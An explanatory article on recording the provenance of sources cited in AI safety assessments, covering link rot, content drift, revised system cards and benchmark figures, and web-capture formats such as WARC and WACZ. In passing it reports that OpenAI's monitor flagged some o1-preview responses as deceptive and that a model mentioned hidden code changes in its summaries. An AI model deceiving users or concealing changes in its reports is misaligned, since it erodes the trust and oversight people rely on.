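# Provenance of evidence cited in AI safety assessments: keeping what a source said so that later audits can check it

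## Claims, sources and records in AI safety assessments

An AI safety assessment is a document that judges the safety of an AI system, or the conduct of the company that develops it, and cites evidence for the judgement. Most of the evidence is other documents, such as a company's account of its own tests, a published policy, a research paper or a table of benchmark scores. A statement based on such a document is a claim, and the document is its source. The provenance of the evidence consists of who published it, when and how the assessor obtained it, and what it contained at that time.

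Most of these sources are on the web, where a publisher can rewrite or remove a document without telling the people who have cited it. Someone who does a later audit, months or years after the assessment, may find different text at the cited address, and then cannot tell whether the assessor misread the source or the publisher changed it. Whether the audit can succeed depends largely on what the assessor saved at the start.

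### The documents that make safety claims

The best-known assessments come from developers. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing the tests it ran and the risks it found. The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), published on September 12, 2024, covers o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that work through a problem in written steps before they answer. A risk report gives a developer's broader estimate of a danger. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page of model summaries, refers to a Risk Report of August 2026 in which the company raised its estimate of "alignment risk" from very low to low (Anthropic, 2026). Alignment risk is the risk that a model behaves in ways the company did not intend.

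Developers also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The form is much older than AI and comes from industries such as nuclear power. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have drafted a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities.

Outsiders also produce assessments. In a third-party evaluation, a body other than the developer tests the model. In a December 2024 edition of the o1 card, OpenAI (2024) mentions tests that the US and UK government AI safety institutes ran before release, but does not include them. Company scorecards rate developers against one another. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives them letter grades in its AI Safety Index. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares companies without grading them in *Common Elements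 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025), which lists which of nine elements appear in the safety policies of twelve companies.

Compliance files are documents a developer uses to show that it follows a law or code. They include the safety framework that California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish, and the unredacted framework that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must make available to regulators.

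All these documents and their sources vary widely. The examples below come from METR's comparison, Anthropic's hub and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a short supplement on how ChatGPT handles users in distress.

| Kind of source | Example |
|---|---|
| Company safety policy | METR quotes page 5 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for the definition of "High" biological risk |
| System card | METR cites the card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on trials of how far the model helps novices |
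| Research paper | OpenAI cites a preprint on StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to prompts written to get round a model's refusals |
| Benchmark | Anthropic reports results on MASK, a public test of whether a model will state what it believes to be false |
| Government document | METR cites a White House memorandum of October 24, 2024 |
| Web page | METR cites a post on Amazon's machine learning blog about securing generative AI |

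Several of these sources are expected to change. OpenAI calls its Preparedness Framework "a living document" in the passage that METR reproduces. The addendum introduces new test sets for mental health and emotional reliance, with a note that they "may evolve over time". On the mental health set, the share of acceptable answers rose from 0.273 for the August 2025 model to 0.926 for the October one. If OpenAI later makes the set harder, new scores under the same name will not be comparable with these. The addendum cites the StrongREJECT preprint without identifying the version OpenAI used.

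### From claim to passage to source

In its comparison, for example, METR writes that OpenAI found o1-preview and o1-mini to reach its "medium" risk threshold because the models can assist experts with the operational planning of known biological threats. A footnote gives the publisher, the title *OpenAI o1 System Card* and the date September 12, 2024.

The claim depends on only a sentence or two of the card, the cited passage. That passage is almost certainly one that Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* also quoted, in which OpenAI reports that the two models can help experts plan the reproduction of a known biological threat. The same article gives OpenAI's overall rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, which was indeed medium.

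A cited claim needs a passage that supports it and a source that contains that passage, and either requirement can fail separately. The passage may still be in the source but not support the claim, or the publisher may have since deleted a sentence that did support it.

Authors differ in how precisely they identify the passage they cite. METR gives page numbers when it quotes company policies, but its footnote for the o1 card names only the document, so an auditor has to search the card for the right sentence. Anthropic puts a section number after many of its summaries. For instance, its statement that Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned hidden code changes in 96.2% of the work summaries it wrote cites Section 6.3.2.4 of that model's system card. This example also shows that a chain of sources can have more than two links. An outside assessor who cites the hub is citing a summary of a system card,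 and the card itself summarises test records that stay inside the company.

### A URL and what it returns

The chain usually ends in a URL, a web address, which is distinct from the document found there. The technical standard for web communication, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), uses "resource" for whatever an address identifies, and "representation" for information that reflects the state of the resource at some time, in a form that a server can send. (The standard refers to URIs, a slightly wider class of identifiers that includes URLs.) A resource need not be a fixed text; one of the standard's examples is the current weather in Laguna Beach. *What's a URI and why does it matter?*, an explainer on the same architecture, describes a representation as a sequence of characters and a media type, such as HTML or JPG, that determines how to interpret them.

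For an auditor, the representation is the content that a server returned for one URL, to one client, at one moment, which is what the assessor read. In a mailing-list message about web architecture, Fielding (2003) used his own thesis as an example. He wrote that its address might return a web page but would never directly identify that page: "If it did, I wouldn't be able to change the representation." The web deliberately allows the content behind a stable address to change, which is useful for most purposes other than citation.

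Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the text METR quotes, gives a single address for "the current version". A citation of that address alone refers to whichever version is in force when the reader visits. METR avoids this ambiguity by adding the version number, v2.2, but the number helps an auditor only if someone has kept a copy of that version.

Two people can open the same URL on the same day and receive different content, because the result can also depend on the software they use, their location and whether they are logged in. A server can hold several representations of one resource, in different formats or languages, and choose among them according to what the client (the program making the request, such as a browser) asks for. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested the same addresses with a simple download program and with an automated browser. Some sites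 sent the download program a test for robots and gave the browser the article. Of the pages that refused the download program, 43.5% returned a success code to the browser, although such a code does not guarantee that the article arrived. Zhang's catalogue of responses also includes a notice that the visitor's location is not supported, a login page in place of the requested document, and a cookie-consent screen with nothing behind it.

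Link rot occurs when a cited URL no longer leads to any content. Content drift occurs when the URL still works but returns something different from what it returned when the assessor cited it. Drift is harder for an auditor to notice, because the page loads with the expected title and gives no sign that anything is missing. Automated checks can fail to distinguish link rot from a working link, because some servers answer a request for a deleted page with a success code and send the homepage or an error notice. A program that reads only the code counts the link as live, even though a person would see that it is dead.

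A page can change after it is cited without affecting the claim that cites it. For example, Anthropic's hub keeps its summaries of several models at one address, so the page changes whenever the company adds a model, even if the entry for an older model stays the same. The auditor therefore needs to know whether the cited passage changed.

### A typical weak record

Suppose that an assessor writes, late in 2024, that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 0.8% of o1-preview's responses as deceptive. The assessor keeps this record of the source (the record is invented, the documents are real):

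- Title: *OpenAI o1 System Card*
- Publisher: OpenAI
- URL: the address of the card's page on OpenAI's website
- Retrieved: November 20, 2024

Many reference lists contain no more than this. An auditor who follows the record today reaches a page with the right title and publisher, marked "Updated: December 5, 2024". There OpenAI reports that 180 of 102,443 o1 responses (0.17%) were flagged, so the assessor appears to have exaggerated the rate almost fivefold.

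The assessor was right. In the September edition, OpenAI reports 811 flagged responses out of the same total of 102,443 (0.79%) and attributes them to o1-preview. The two editions also differ elsewhere. The September card's tests for factual errors include BirthdayFacts, but the corresponding table on the December page omits it and lists PersonQA. OpenAI (2024) also issued a PDF dated December 5, 2024, so at least three items share a title and publisher.

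The retrieval date helps a little. Because it falls before the update, the auditor can suspect that the assessor saw an earlier text, but cannot recover that text from the date. If the assessor had retrieved the page in January 2025, the date would give no reason to suspect this. METR's footnote is more useful because it gives the card's publication date, which identifies the September edition. The September PDF is also still on OpenAI's server, so an auditor who thinks to look for it can resolve the question. The assessor cannot rely on this, however, because OpenAI could remove the file at any time.

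To reach a verdict without luck, the auditor needs to know:

1. what the source said when the assessor read it;
2. whether the copy that someone stored at the time is still intact;
3. whether the cited passage supports the claim.

An auditor can use the weak record to decide where to start looking, but can't answer any of these questions from it. Answering the first two requires a capture, meaning the saved content and the details of how and when the assessor obtained it.

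Even with a perfect copy of the source, an auditor still has to read the passage and its qualifications to judge whether it supports the claim. The September card supports the statement that a monitor flagged 0.8% of responses, but not the stronger statement that o1-preview knowingly deceives users 0.8% of the time. The monitor was itself a language model, which OpenAI found to be 92% accurate on a small validation set, and the prompts were synthetic rather than drawn from real conversations. About half of the flagged responses fell into two categories that OpenAI describes as unintentional errors or as relatively harmless cases, such as answers cut off for length.

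### Authenticity, integrity and truth

Discussions of evidence often run together three properties that a stored source may or may not have.

Authenticity means that the content came from the publisher named in the record. An assessor who downloads a system card over a secure (https) connection has good reason to believe this at the time. Fielding defines such a connection as one that authenticates the server as acting for the owner of the address and protects the data sent between server and client. That protection ends when the connection closes, and the saved PDF contains nothing from the exchange that a stranger could later use to confirm where the file came from.

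Integrity means that the content has not changed since capture. Archivists use a closely related term, fixity, to mean that a stored copy has not changed since the archive received it. If an assessor captures a page in March, accidentally edits the file in April and deposits it with an archive in May, the archive can demonstrate the copy's fixity even though the copy lost its integrity in April. Integrity also does not establish authenticity, because a forged system card can be stored unchanged.

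Truth is whether what the source said is correct, and it is independent of the other two. For example, OpenAI's December 2024 page on o1 attributes the 0.17% figure to o1, but the paragraph describing the method says that the monitor ran on responses from o1-preview. One of the two statements may be left over from the September text, or there may be another explanation. An authentic, intact copy of the page preserves the discrepancy but doesn't help resolve it.

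In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi argued that the tests reported in the card were largely not run on the o1 model that OpenAI had released. OpenAI's own page partly supports this. There, OpenAI states that outside testers and its own evaluations for severe risks used a near-final version of the model, and that it judged the results applicable to the release because the later improvements were incremental. An assessment that cites the card as evidence of the released model's safety therefore depends on that judgement as well as on the test results. On December 11, thezvi asked OpenAI which parts of the card reflected the full model, and two days later had received no substantive reply.

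## Why a label, a URL and a date do not show what a source said

An assessor who writes down only a title, a URL and a retrieval date has recorded where they looked and when, but not what they read. If the page could have contained either of two texts at the time, a later auditor cannot tell from that record which one the assessor saw. A more careful title or a more exact date does not solve this alone.

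### The argument in steps

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made of small games without instructions, which tests whether an AI system can work out the rules by playing. In *ARC-AGI-3*, a paper published in March 2026 and revised in April, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported how leading models scored when the benchmark came out. The best score is 0.37% in the March version and 0.50% in the revised one.

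Suppose an assessor cites the paper for the best score and records its title, its URL and the date "April 2026".

1. The record contains a label, a URL and a time. The assessor could fill in all three without opening the paper.
2. Call the version with 0.37% A and the version with 0.50% B. In April the URL returned A until the foundation posted the revision, and B afterwards.
3. An assessor who read A and an assessor who read B would write the same record.
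4. An auditor who has only the record therefore has the same evidence in both cases. Any method of working out the content from it gives the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in at least one.
5. To tell A from B, the auditor needs something that differs between the two cases. That has to be the content, or something that a person copied or computed from it.

If two different source texts produce the same record, any method an auditor applies to that record will give the same result for both.

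An auditor could use an exact time to distinguish A from B here, but would also need to know when the foundation posted the revision, which is not in the record. If a server sends different content to different readers, even the exact time is not enough.

Auditors can usually check a citation against the live page, but this is reliable only if the page has not changed, which a label, a URL and a date cannot establish. If it has changed, the check can make an accurate assessor look wrong, as happened with a later edition of the o1 system card. It can also make an inaccurate assessor look right. Someone who carelessly wrote "0.50%" in March 2026, when the paper gave 0.37%, would match the current text.

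An auditor can't use the claim to work out what the source said, because the claim is what the audit is checking. A word-for-word quotation in the record is more useful because it preserves some of the source's text. But the person whose reading is being checked chose the quotation, and it usually leaves out the qualifications around the quoted sentence.

This is true however often pages change. The gap in the record does no harm for pages that never change, but an auditor can't tell from the record which pages those are.

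### When an outside party keeps the versions

Some URLs do identify a fixed version of a source. The preprint server arXiv numbers the versions of each paper and keeps the old ones, so a URL ending in "v1" leads to the first version, while a URL with no version number leads to the latest. An assessor who cited the March text of the ARC-AGI-3 paper could have shown which version they meant by adding its version number to the URL.

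Writers can also cite specific versions of software and data. Git, a system for tracking changes to code, gives every saved state of a project (a commit) its own identifier. A link that includes the identifier leads to those exact files, while a link to the project's main page leads to whatever is there today. Zenodo, a repository for research data, issues DOIs, which are identifiers meant to keep working when a publication moves to a new address. Each version of a dataset gets its own DOI, and another DOI covers all the versions.

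These cases fit the argument because somebody has kept the content the auditor needs. A version number identifies one item in that party's store, so it is only as useful as the store.

Macgregor and Davidson (2025), in *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion*, found that more than a fifth of the European research repositories they traced no longer served content at their known address. About 12,000 scholarly works cite or use content at some 19,000 locations in those repositories. Some of the repositories had reopened at a new address without redirecting the old one, so part of the content probably survives, but a reader would have to find the new address.

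The owner of a code project can delete it, and the commit identifier then no longer leads to the code. DOIs break too. In *Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think* (2016), a blogger on digital preservation describes copying the DOI link for a paper about making links persist from the publisher's own page, and later finding that the link did not work.

An auditor may also know exactly which version of a document was reviewed and still be unable to read it. In March 2026 METR (2026) published reviews of Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report for the model Claude Opus 4.6. METR identifies the versions it reviewed by date, February 11 and March 3, and explains how its two reviews differ, which is much better than citing the title alone. But Anthropic had given METR an unredacted text that outside auditors cannot read, and METR expected the public version to be updated to match the March document in content,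 "though not necessarily in exact wording".

### Revised figures

The two versions of the ARC-AGI-3 paper differ on which model leads as well as on the best score. In the March version, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 0.37% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 has 0.25%. In the revised version, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. Both versions present their figures as the scores at release, so an assessor who writes "at release" still hasn't specified which figures they mean.

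The scores changed partly because the ARC Prize Foundation changed how it scores a game. A model's score on a level is the square of h/a, where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the number a reference human took (a cap limits the credit for beating the human). In March the reference was the second-best human on that level. The revised paper uses the "upper-median" human, for example the third of four or five people who finished the level. Every score rises when the reference human takes more actions. A model that takes 100 actions scores 1% against a human who took 10 and 1.96% against one who took 14. This change may not explain the whole revision, because Opus 4.6's score doubled while Gemini's barely moved.

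METR's correction is a plainer case of recalculation. METR measures AI models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human needs. To estimate it, METR gives a model a few hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fit the results. METR (2026) explains in a post of March 20 that its software also penalised large values of β, which made the curves too flat. The strongest models succeed at most of the tasks, and few tasks are long enough to show where they start to fail. For these models, a curve that is too flat puts the 50% point at too long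 a task time.

METR fixed the mistake on March 3, 2026. The horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is now 11 hours 59 minutes.

According to the update log on METR's live page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Opus 4.6 on February 20 and made the correction eleven days later. An assessor who copied the figure between those dates has a number that the page no longer shows. The log gives the date and cause of the correction but not the old values. An auditor could still try to recover them from the March 20 post, which includes a chart comparing the old and new results, or from METR's published code and data.

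METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and renamed its results from Time Horizon 1.0 to Time Horizon 1.1. Its results page still lists both versions. The March correction did not change the version number, so the label "Time Horizon 1.1" can refer to either of two sets of values.

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one Capabilities Index, and its score for OpenAI's o1 varies slightly between editions. An auditor could easily mistake such a small difference for a copying error by the assessor.

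### Revised documents

OpenAI dated its system card for GPT-5.5 April 23, 2026, and updated it the next day. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company web pages, reproduces the update note, in which OpenAI says it added information on safeguards for offering GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro through the API, the interface that lets other companies build on the models. The page still carries the date April 23, so that date doesn't show which version an assessor read. A retrieval date of April 24 doesn't either, unless the assessor recorded the hour. An auditor can tell from the note that citations about API safeguards need care, but not which sentences are new.

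Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy led to a public dispute. The policy sorts models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In the first version, published in September 2023, Anthropic wrote that it would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. The journalist Lovely (2025) reported in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the policy then in force did not publicly define ASL-4, and that Anthropic had dropped the earlier commitment without making this clear.

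Anthropic disagreed. A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that, since a revision in October 2024, the levels stand for increasingly strict safeguards and no longer require the company to define future standards in advance. The spokesperson also pointed to the past versions on Anthropic's website, which describe major changes, and denied that the company could alter the policy at any time, saying that the board must approve changes. After the article appeared, Anthropic added that its current policy defines capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely replied that the 2023 commitment had also covered "warning sign evaluations", and that the current policy does not set these out in the promised detail.

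The two sides disagree less about visibility than the article's title suggests. As Lovely now describes it, the main version history does not mention the dropped commitment, but a redline PDF (a copy with the changes marked) on the same page discusses it. Someone who read only the version history would have missed the change. Lovely's complaint is fair, because ordinary readers should not need a marked-up PDF to learn that a company has withdrawn a promise. For an auditor, it matters more that Anthropic kept the old versions, because an auditor can still check the 2023 wording.

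Lovely's article has changed too. According to a note at the top, Lovely updated it after publication to add Anthropic's further response and clarify the point about the redline PDF. In the text, Lovely marks the further response as a later addition but does not mark the words about the PDF. An assessor who cited the original article as evidence that Anthropic never disclosed the change would now be citing a page that contradicts the claim.

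The same article reports that TIME published a story about Claude Opus 4 on the day of the release, took it down and later restored it. The restored story carried the time 6:45 a.m. Pacific but did not reappear until 9:45, a discrepancy Lovely attributes to a time-zone error. The printed time would mislead an auditor about whether the story was online during those three hours.

### What a retrieval date can do

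A cited source can change in four ways, which can overlap. In a disclosed revision, the publisher changes the text and tells readers, while in an undisclosed revision it changes the text without telling them. In a recalculation, it recomputes a published figure with new data or a new method. In a removal, it takes the source offline.

| Kind of change | Example | What the retrieval date adds |
|---|---|---|
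| Disclosed revision | OpenAI's update to the GPT-5.5 card | Places the assessor before or after the update, unless both fall on the same day |
| Undisclosed revision | New links to other articles on the GPT-5.5 card page in September 2026, which ConductAtlas found by comparing copies | Nothing, unless someone else kept dated copies |
| Recalculation | METR's correction of March 3, 2026 | Places the figure before or after the correction, if the publisher dated it |
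| Removal | TIME's story on Claude Opus 4 | Suggests when the page was online, and so where to look in a web archive |

The date helps most when the publisher has disclosed the revision and kept the old version. Anthropic's policy meets that condition, so an auditor with a retrieval date from early 2024 can go straight to the version then in force. For METR's results page, the auditor would know that a figure from late February 2026 predates the correction, but would have to find that figure elsewhere. If a revision is undisclosed, the auditor has no reason to suspect the page. Lovely and Anthropic disagree about whether the company's dropped commitment was an undisclosed revision.

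A date is worth recording, to the minute and with a time zone if possible, because an auditor can use it to find the right copy in a dated collection. But the date can't show what the source said if no copy was kept.

### How often cited pages change or disappear

Most of the evidence comes from scholarly publishing. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory and the University of Edinburgh ran two large studies of links from scientific articles to the "web at large", which includes project sites, blogs and software pages but not other papers. *Content referenced in scholarly articles is drifting* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2017) describes both studies.

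For the earlier study, published in 2014, Klein and colleagues took more than a million links from over 3.5 million articles published between 1997 and 2012 and tried each one on the live web. According to the *Nature* report reproduced in *The Trouble With Reference Rot* (Price, 2015), 13% of the links in arXiv papers from 2012 and 22% of those in Elsevier journal articles from that year were dead. The researchers also looked for archived copies and found that about 75% of all the links had none from within two weeks of the article's publication, so even a reader who knew the exact date would often have found no copy from around then.

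That study did not compare old and new text, but *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) did, using the same set of links. Nobody had saved the linked pages as the citing authors saw them, a problem any auditor faces, so Jones and colleagues had to work around it.

1. They searched 19 web archives for the last snapshot of each page before the article's publication and the first one after it.
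2. They compared the text of the two snapshots with four measures of similarity. If all four gave a perfect score, they assumed that the page had not changed in between and that the author had seen this text.
3. They compared that text with the live page in August 2015, using the same four measures.

*Reference Rot Is Worse Than You Think* reports on about 1.06 million links. Of these, 648,253 had text snapshots from before and after the publication date, and the two snapshots matched for 313,591 of them. More than a fifth of those 313,591 pages had since gone. For the 241,091 that could still be compared, the live text differed from the snapshot in 76% of cases. Even in papers from 2012, about 75% of references had changed in roughly three years. Among arXiv papers from 2003 to 2005, only about one reference in ten was unchanged.

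Two features of the study's design bias this estimate in opposite directions. The test for change was very strict, so a new menu item or an updated copyright year could count as drift, which raises the figure. But the researchers could only study pages that had stayed the same around the publication date. They had to drop 334,662 links whose two snapshots already differed, and those pages were probably less stable than the ones that remained, so dropping them would lower the figure. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how often the text of such pages changes at all, but not of how much it changes.

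Smaller studies support this. The same blog post quotes results from Andy Jackson of the British Library, who found that half of the content in a sample from the UK Web Archive was lost to dead links or drift after one year, and 60% after two. Macgregor and Davidson cite a 2017 study of doctoral theses at one university, in which 23% of the references were dead and about 50% had drifted.

Citations outside science have the same problem. The Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain and colleagues found that about half of the links in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the material the justices had cited. Zittrain and other colleagues later studied New York Times articles from 1996 to 2019 and found that a quarter of the links to specific outside pages were dead.

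The broadest recent figures come from the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024). In October 2023, the researchers tried to load 999,989 pages that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had collected between 2013 and 2023. They could no longer reach 25% of the pages, including 38% of those collected in 2013 and already 8% of those collected in 2023. In most cases the page had gone but the website was still running. In a sample of Wikipedia articles, 11% of the reference links were dead, and 54% of the articles had at least one dead reference link.

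These counts are cautious because Chapekis and colleagues treated a page as gone only if the server returned one of nine error codes or no valid code. This method would miss a deleted page whose server still returns a success code. They also chose not to count pages whose content had changed, so the 25% estimates only link rot and does not contradict the 76% for drift.

None of these studies sampled AI safety assessments. Many sources in such assessments are recent documents on the sites of well-funded companies, so link rot may be less common. Drift may be more common, because assessments also cite live leaderboards and policies that companies intend to revise. Estimates also depend on the method of measurement. A 2026 study that refetched pages put silent drift at 5.8%, not 21.9%. The research gives good reason to expect that some citations in any long assessment will fail within a few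 years, but no reliable figure for how many.

### Changed text and lost support

A change to a cited page removes support for a claim only if it affects the cited passage, or something that gives the passage its meaning, and the new text no longer supports the claim. Jones and colleagues measured only whether the page's text had changed.

The ARC-AGI-3 revision shows that a change to a paper can affect some claims that cite it and not others. Suppose that three assessors relied on the March version. The first wrote that leading AI systems score below 1%, which the revised abstract still supports. The second wrote that the best score was 0.37%, which the revised paper contradicts. The third wrote that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score, but in the revised paper Opus 4.6 leads. Similarly, the claim that the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 exceeds eight hours is still supported after METR's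 correction, but a claim that quotes the February figure is not.

The amount of changed text is a poor guide to whether the cited information changed. Replacing 0.37% with 0.50% alters only two digits in a long paper and would barely affect a measure of the overall similarity of the two versions. Redesigning a company's website can change most of the words around a system card without changing the card. In September 2026 ConductAtlas recorded changes to three of the ten sentences it had extracted from the GPT-5.5 card page. Two were in the list of links to other articles, and the third was the removal of a repeated title at the top of the page.

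Human readers give a lower estimate of serious drift than text comparison does. In the New York Times study, reviewers checked a sample of working links and judged that about 13% of the pages had drifted significantly from what the article referred to. Much of the gap between 13% and 76% probably comes from asking whether a page still serves its purpose instead of whether every word is the same, though the samples also differ in age and type. The reviewers' question is still looser than an auditor's, because a page can stay on the same subject and lose the one number that an assessor cited.

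A passage can also stay the same while its meaning changes. In October 2024, Anthropic revised its policy and changed what an AI Safety Level is. An older page stating that a model meets the ASL-2 standard may be unchanged, but a reader who looks up "ASL-2" in the current policy will find a different definition from the one that applied when Anthropic wrote the page. To check such a claim, an auditor needs the old policy as well as the old page.

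An assessor's wording affects how easily a claim can lose its support. The statement that Anthropic "commits to define ASL-4 by the time it reaches ASL-3" was no longer supported once the company revised the policy. An assessor can avoid this problem by writing that Anthropic made the commitment in September 2023, which remains supported as long as someone has a copy of the 2023 version.

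## Capturing the content of a source

An assessor can make sure a copy of a source exists by saving one while reading it. For a web page, saving a single file is not enough, because a browser builds the page from many separate responses. The file the server sent, the text on the screen and a screenshot can all differ, so a careful capture includes several of these.

### The layers of a capture

In an invented example, an assessor wants to cite a page on which a company lists its models' test scores. The assessor's browser sends a request for the address, with headers that name the browser and the languages and formats it accepts. The server may redirect the browser one or more times before it returns a response with headers and a body. Here the body is an HTML file with the page's headings and an empty table. The browser then requests the files that the HTML refers to, such as images, style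 sheets and scripts, and one script downloads a data file and writes the scores into the table. The assessor can read the score, take a screenshot, extract the text and mark the cited passage only after the script has filled in the table.

An assessor who saved only the body would have the empty table. Every other layer has gaps too.

| Layer | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The address, the time and what the browser told the server about itself | Other things the server may have taken into account, such as the reader's location |
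| Redirects | Which address the content finally came from | Why the publisher sent the reader there |
| Response headers | The status code, the type of content and any dates the server gave | Whether the server was right about these |
| Body | The exact file the server sent, which for a PDF is the whole document | Anything that scripts add afterwards |
| Embedded files | Charts, images and data that the page loads separately | Files that load only when a reader clicks or scrolls |
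| Rendered page | The text and structure after the scripts have run | Content that the browser failed to load |
| Screenshot | The layout, such as which heading stands above a number | Link addresses, searchable text and anything outside the picture |
| Extracted text | Words that a person or program can search | Charts, and often the arrangement of tables and footnotes |
| Marked passage | The words or figure on which the claim depends | Qualifications elsewhere in the source |

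A screenshot is the easiest layer to read and the easiest to fake, since anyone can change the text of a page in their own browser before taking the picture. The body and the embedded files are harder to read, but an auditor can check the screenshot against them. This check is most useful for catching honest mistakes, because an assessor who wanted to deceive could forge every layer, and an auditor would need a copy from someone else to detect the forgery.

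The assessor should copy the exact words of a passage and note its page, heading or section number. For a table cell, the assessor should note the row, column heading, unit and caption, and include the paragraph that explains the method. That paragraph may conflict with the way the page presents the figure, as it did on OpenAI's December 2024 page about o1.

### WARC, WACZ and simpler files

Web archives keep most of these layers in WARC (Web ARChive) files. The International Internet Preservation Consortium (IIPC), a group of national libraries and the Internet Archive, developed the format. It became an ISO standard in May 2009, according to the Bibliothèque nationale de France, and ISO revised it in August 2017.

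A WARC file is a series of records, each with a short text header and a block of content. IIPC's *The WARC Format 1.0* defines eight types of record. The two that matter most for a single page are "request" and "response", which hold the complete messages that the client and server exchanged, including headers. Every record has its own identifier and the time the capture began, to the second. A response record should also give the server's IP address. If the program detects that it cut the response short, it has to note this in the record, and it can give the reason, such as a time limit or a lost connection.

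To save everything on a page in such a file, the capturing program has to work like a browser. For *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, a study of web archives, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) used an automated browser that ran each page's scripts and saved all the embedded files, with their headers, as WARC. The same file can also hold the rendered page. The download program Wpull, according to its *WARC Specification*, stores the state of a page as HTML, PDF or an image and links it to a log of the steps the program performed first. Such a log is useful when the cited figure appears only after someone opens a tab or sets a filter.

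WARC has two weaknesses as evidence. First, the standard has no convention for recording the certificates that a server presents over a secure connection, so a WARC file is no better proof of origin than a saved PDF. Second, when a program fetches content it has already saved, it may write a "revisit" record, which holds the date of the new visit and some headers but not the content. An assessor who passes on only the newer file may therefore leave out the content.

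Finding one page in a large WARC file also requires an index. WACZ, which the Library of Congress dates to January 2021, packs WARC files and an index into a single ZIP file. A WACZ file must also contain a list of the saved pages with their times, and a manifest giving the size and digest of each file inside. The list can include each page's extracted text. An assessor can email a WACZ file or put it on an ordinary web server, and an auditor can open it in a browser. Webrecorder, the team that developed the format, labels the specification a draft with no official standing, but this is a small risk because an auditor could still unzip the file and read the WARC data if people stopped using WACZ.

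Many sources in AI safety assessments need neither format. If a developer publishes a system card as a PDF, the downloaded file is the source and usually includes its charts and fonts. The assessor needs to add only the address, any redirects, the time and the response headers. When an assessor prints a web page to PDF, the browser creates the file and may leave out menus, collapsed sections or wide tables. A printed PDF is enough for an ordinary article if the cited passage and its context are visible, though the HTML is worth saving too. A text file is enough for a plain-text source, such as the instructions in a code project, but not for a claim that depends on a chart or the layout of a table.

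### Successful downloads without the page

A program that saves a few hundred sources overnight will report most of them as successes if it relies on the status code 200, which means "OK". In October 2026, Zhang measured how often this is wrong across 10,307 addresses. Of these, 7,293 were pages and 3,014 were made-up addresses, two on each of 1,507 websites, which should produce an error.

The pages came from six groups. Three were samples of websites at different levels of popularity, one was a set of popular sites that can send their pages in a simple text format, and one contained links from files that site owners write for language models. The sixth and largest contained 4,795 web pages cited in ExpertQA, a dataset of AI-generated answers whose claims and sources experts have checked.

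Zhang used two clients. The static client, a simple download program, followed redirects but ran no scripts. The rendered client, an automated browser, ran the scripts and saved the visible text and a screenshot. The static client received an HTTP 200 (success) status for 60.2% of the pages. A language model then sorted the static client's successful responses, including those from made-up addresses, into seven types.

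| Type | What the static client received | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The main content of the requested page | 3,575 |
| Shell | Menus or an empty frame without the main content | 354 |
| Error or substitute | An error message, or a different page such as the homepage | 341 |
| Challenge | A test for robots | 159 |
| Block | A refusal, for example because of the visitor's location | 83 |
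| Parked | A placeholder on an unused domain | 27 |
| Consent wall | Only a request to accept cookies or privacy terms | 21 |

Zhang counted a response as unusable if it was not of the content type, or if it was but its static text kept less than half of what the rendered text contained, averaged over sentences and numerical facts. By this rule, 20.9% of the pages that the static client fetched "successfully" had no usable main content. The share ranged from 9.8% for the links meant for language models to 26.3% for the 10,000 most popular sites, and was 23.2% for the cited sources. Four hosts of documents and scientific papers produced about two thirds of the blocks and challenges among the cited sources, so an assessor's rate will depend heavily on which publishers they cite.

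Smaller losses were also common. Among pages where both clients received content, 17.3% lost more than a tenth of their sentences and figures in the static version. Losing even one sentence could matter if it contains a qualification that a claim needs.

The failed fetches greatly inflated the estimate of content drift. Zhang took 6,156 pairs of a claim and a cited source from ExpertQA, each with a passage from the source as it read in 2023. Zhang also used the language model to judge whether that passage supported the claim, and whether the current page still did. When Zhang counted every response with HTTP status 200 as the cited page, 274 of 1,254 pairs (21.9%) appeared to have lost their support without any visible error. In 217 of those cases, the static client had not received usable content. It had received an error, substitute or parked page in 96 cases, a block or challenge in 73,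 and a shell or partial page in 48. After Zhang removed all the unusable fetches, 57 of 981 pairs (5.8%) had drifted.

A simple download program may receive a page that tests whether the visitor is human instead of the source it requested. An auditor who uses such a program could therefore wrongly accuse publishers of changing their pages. The same failure does more harm at the time of capture, because an assessor may store the test page under the title of a system card and discover the mistake only after the publisher has taken the card down.

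### Checking a capture when it is made

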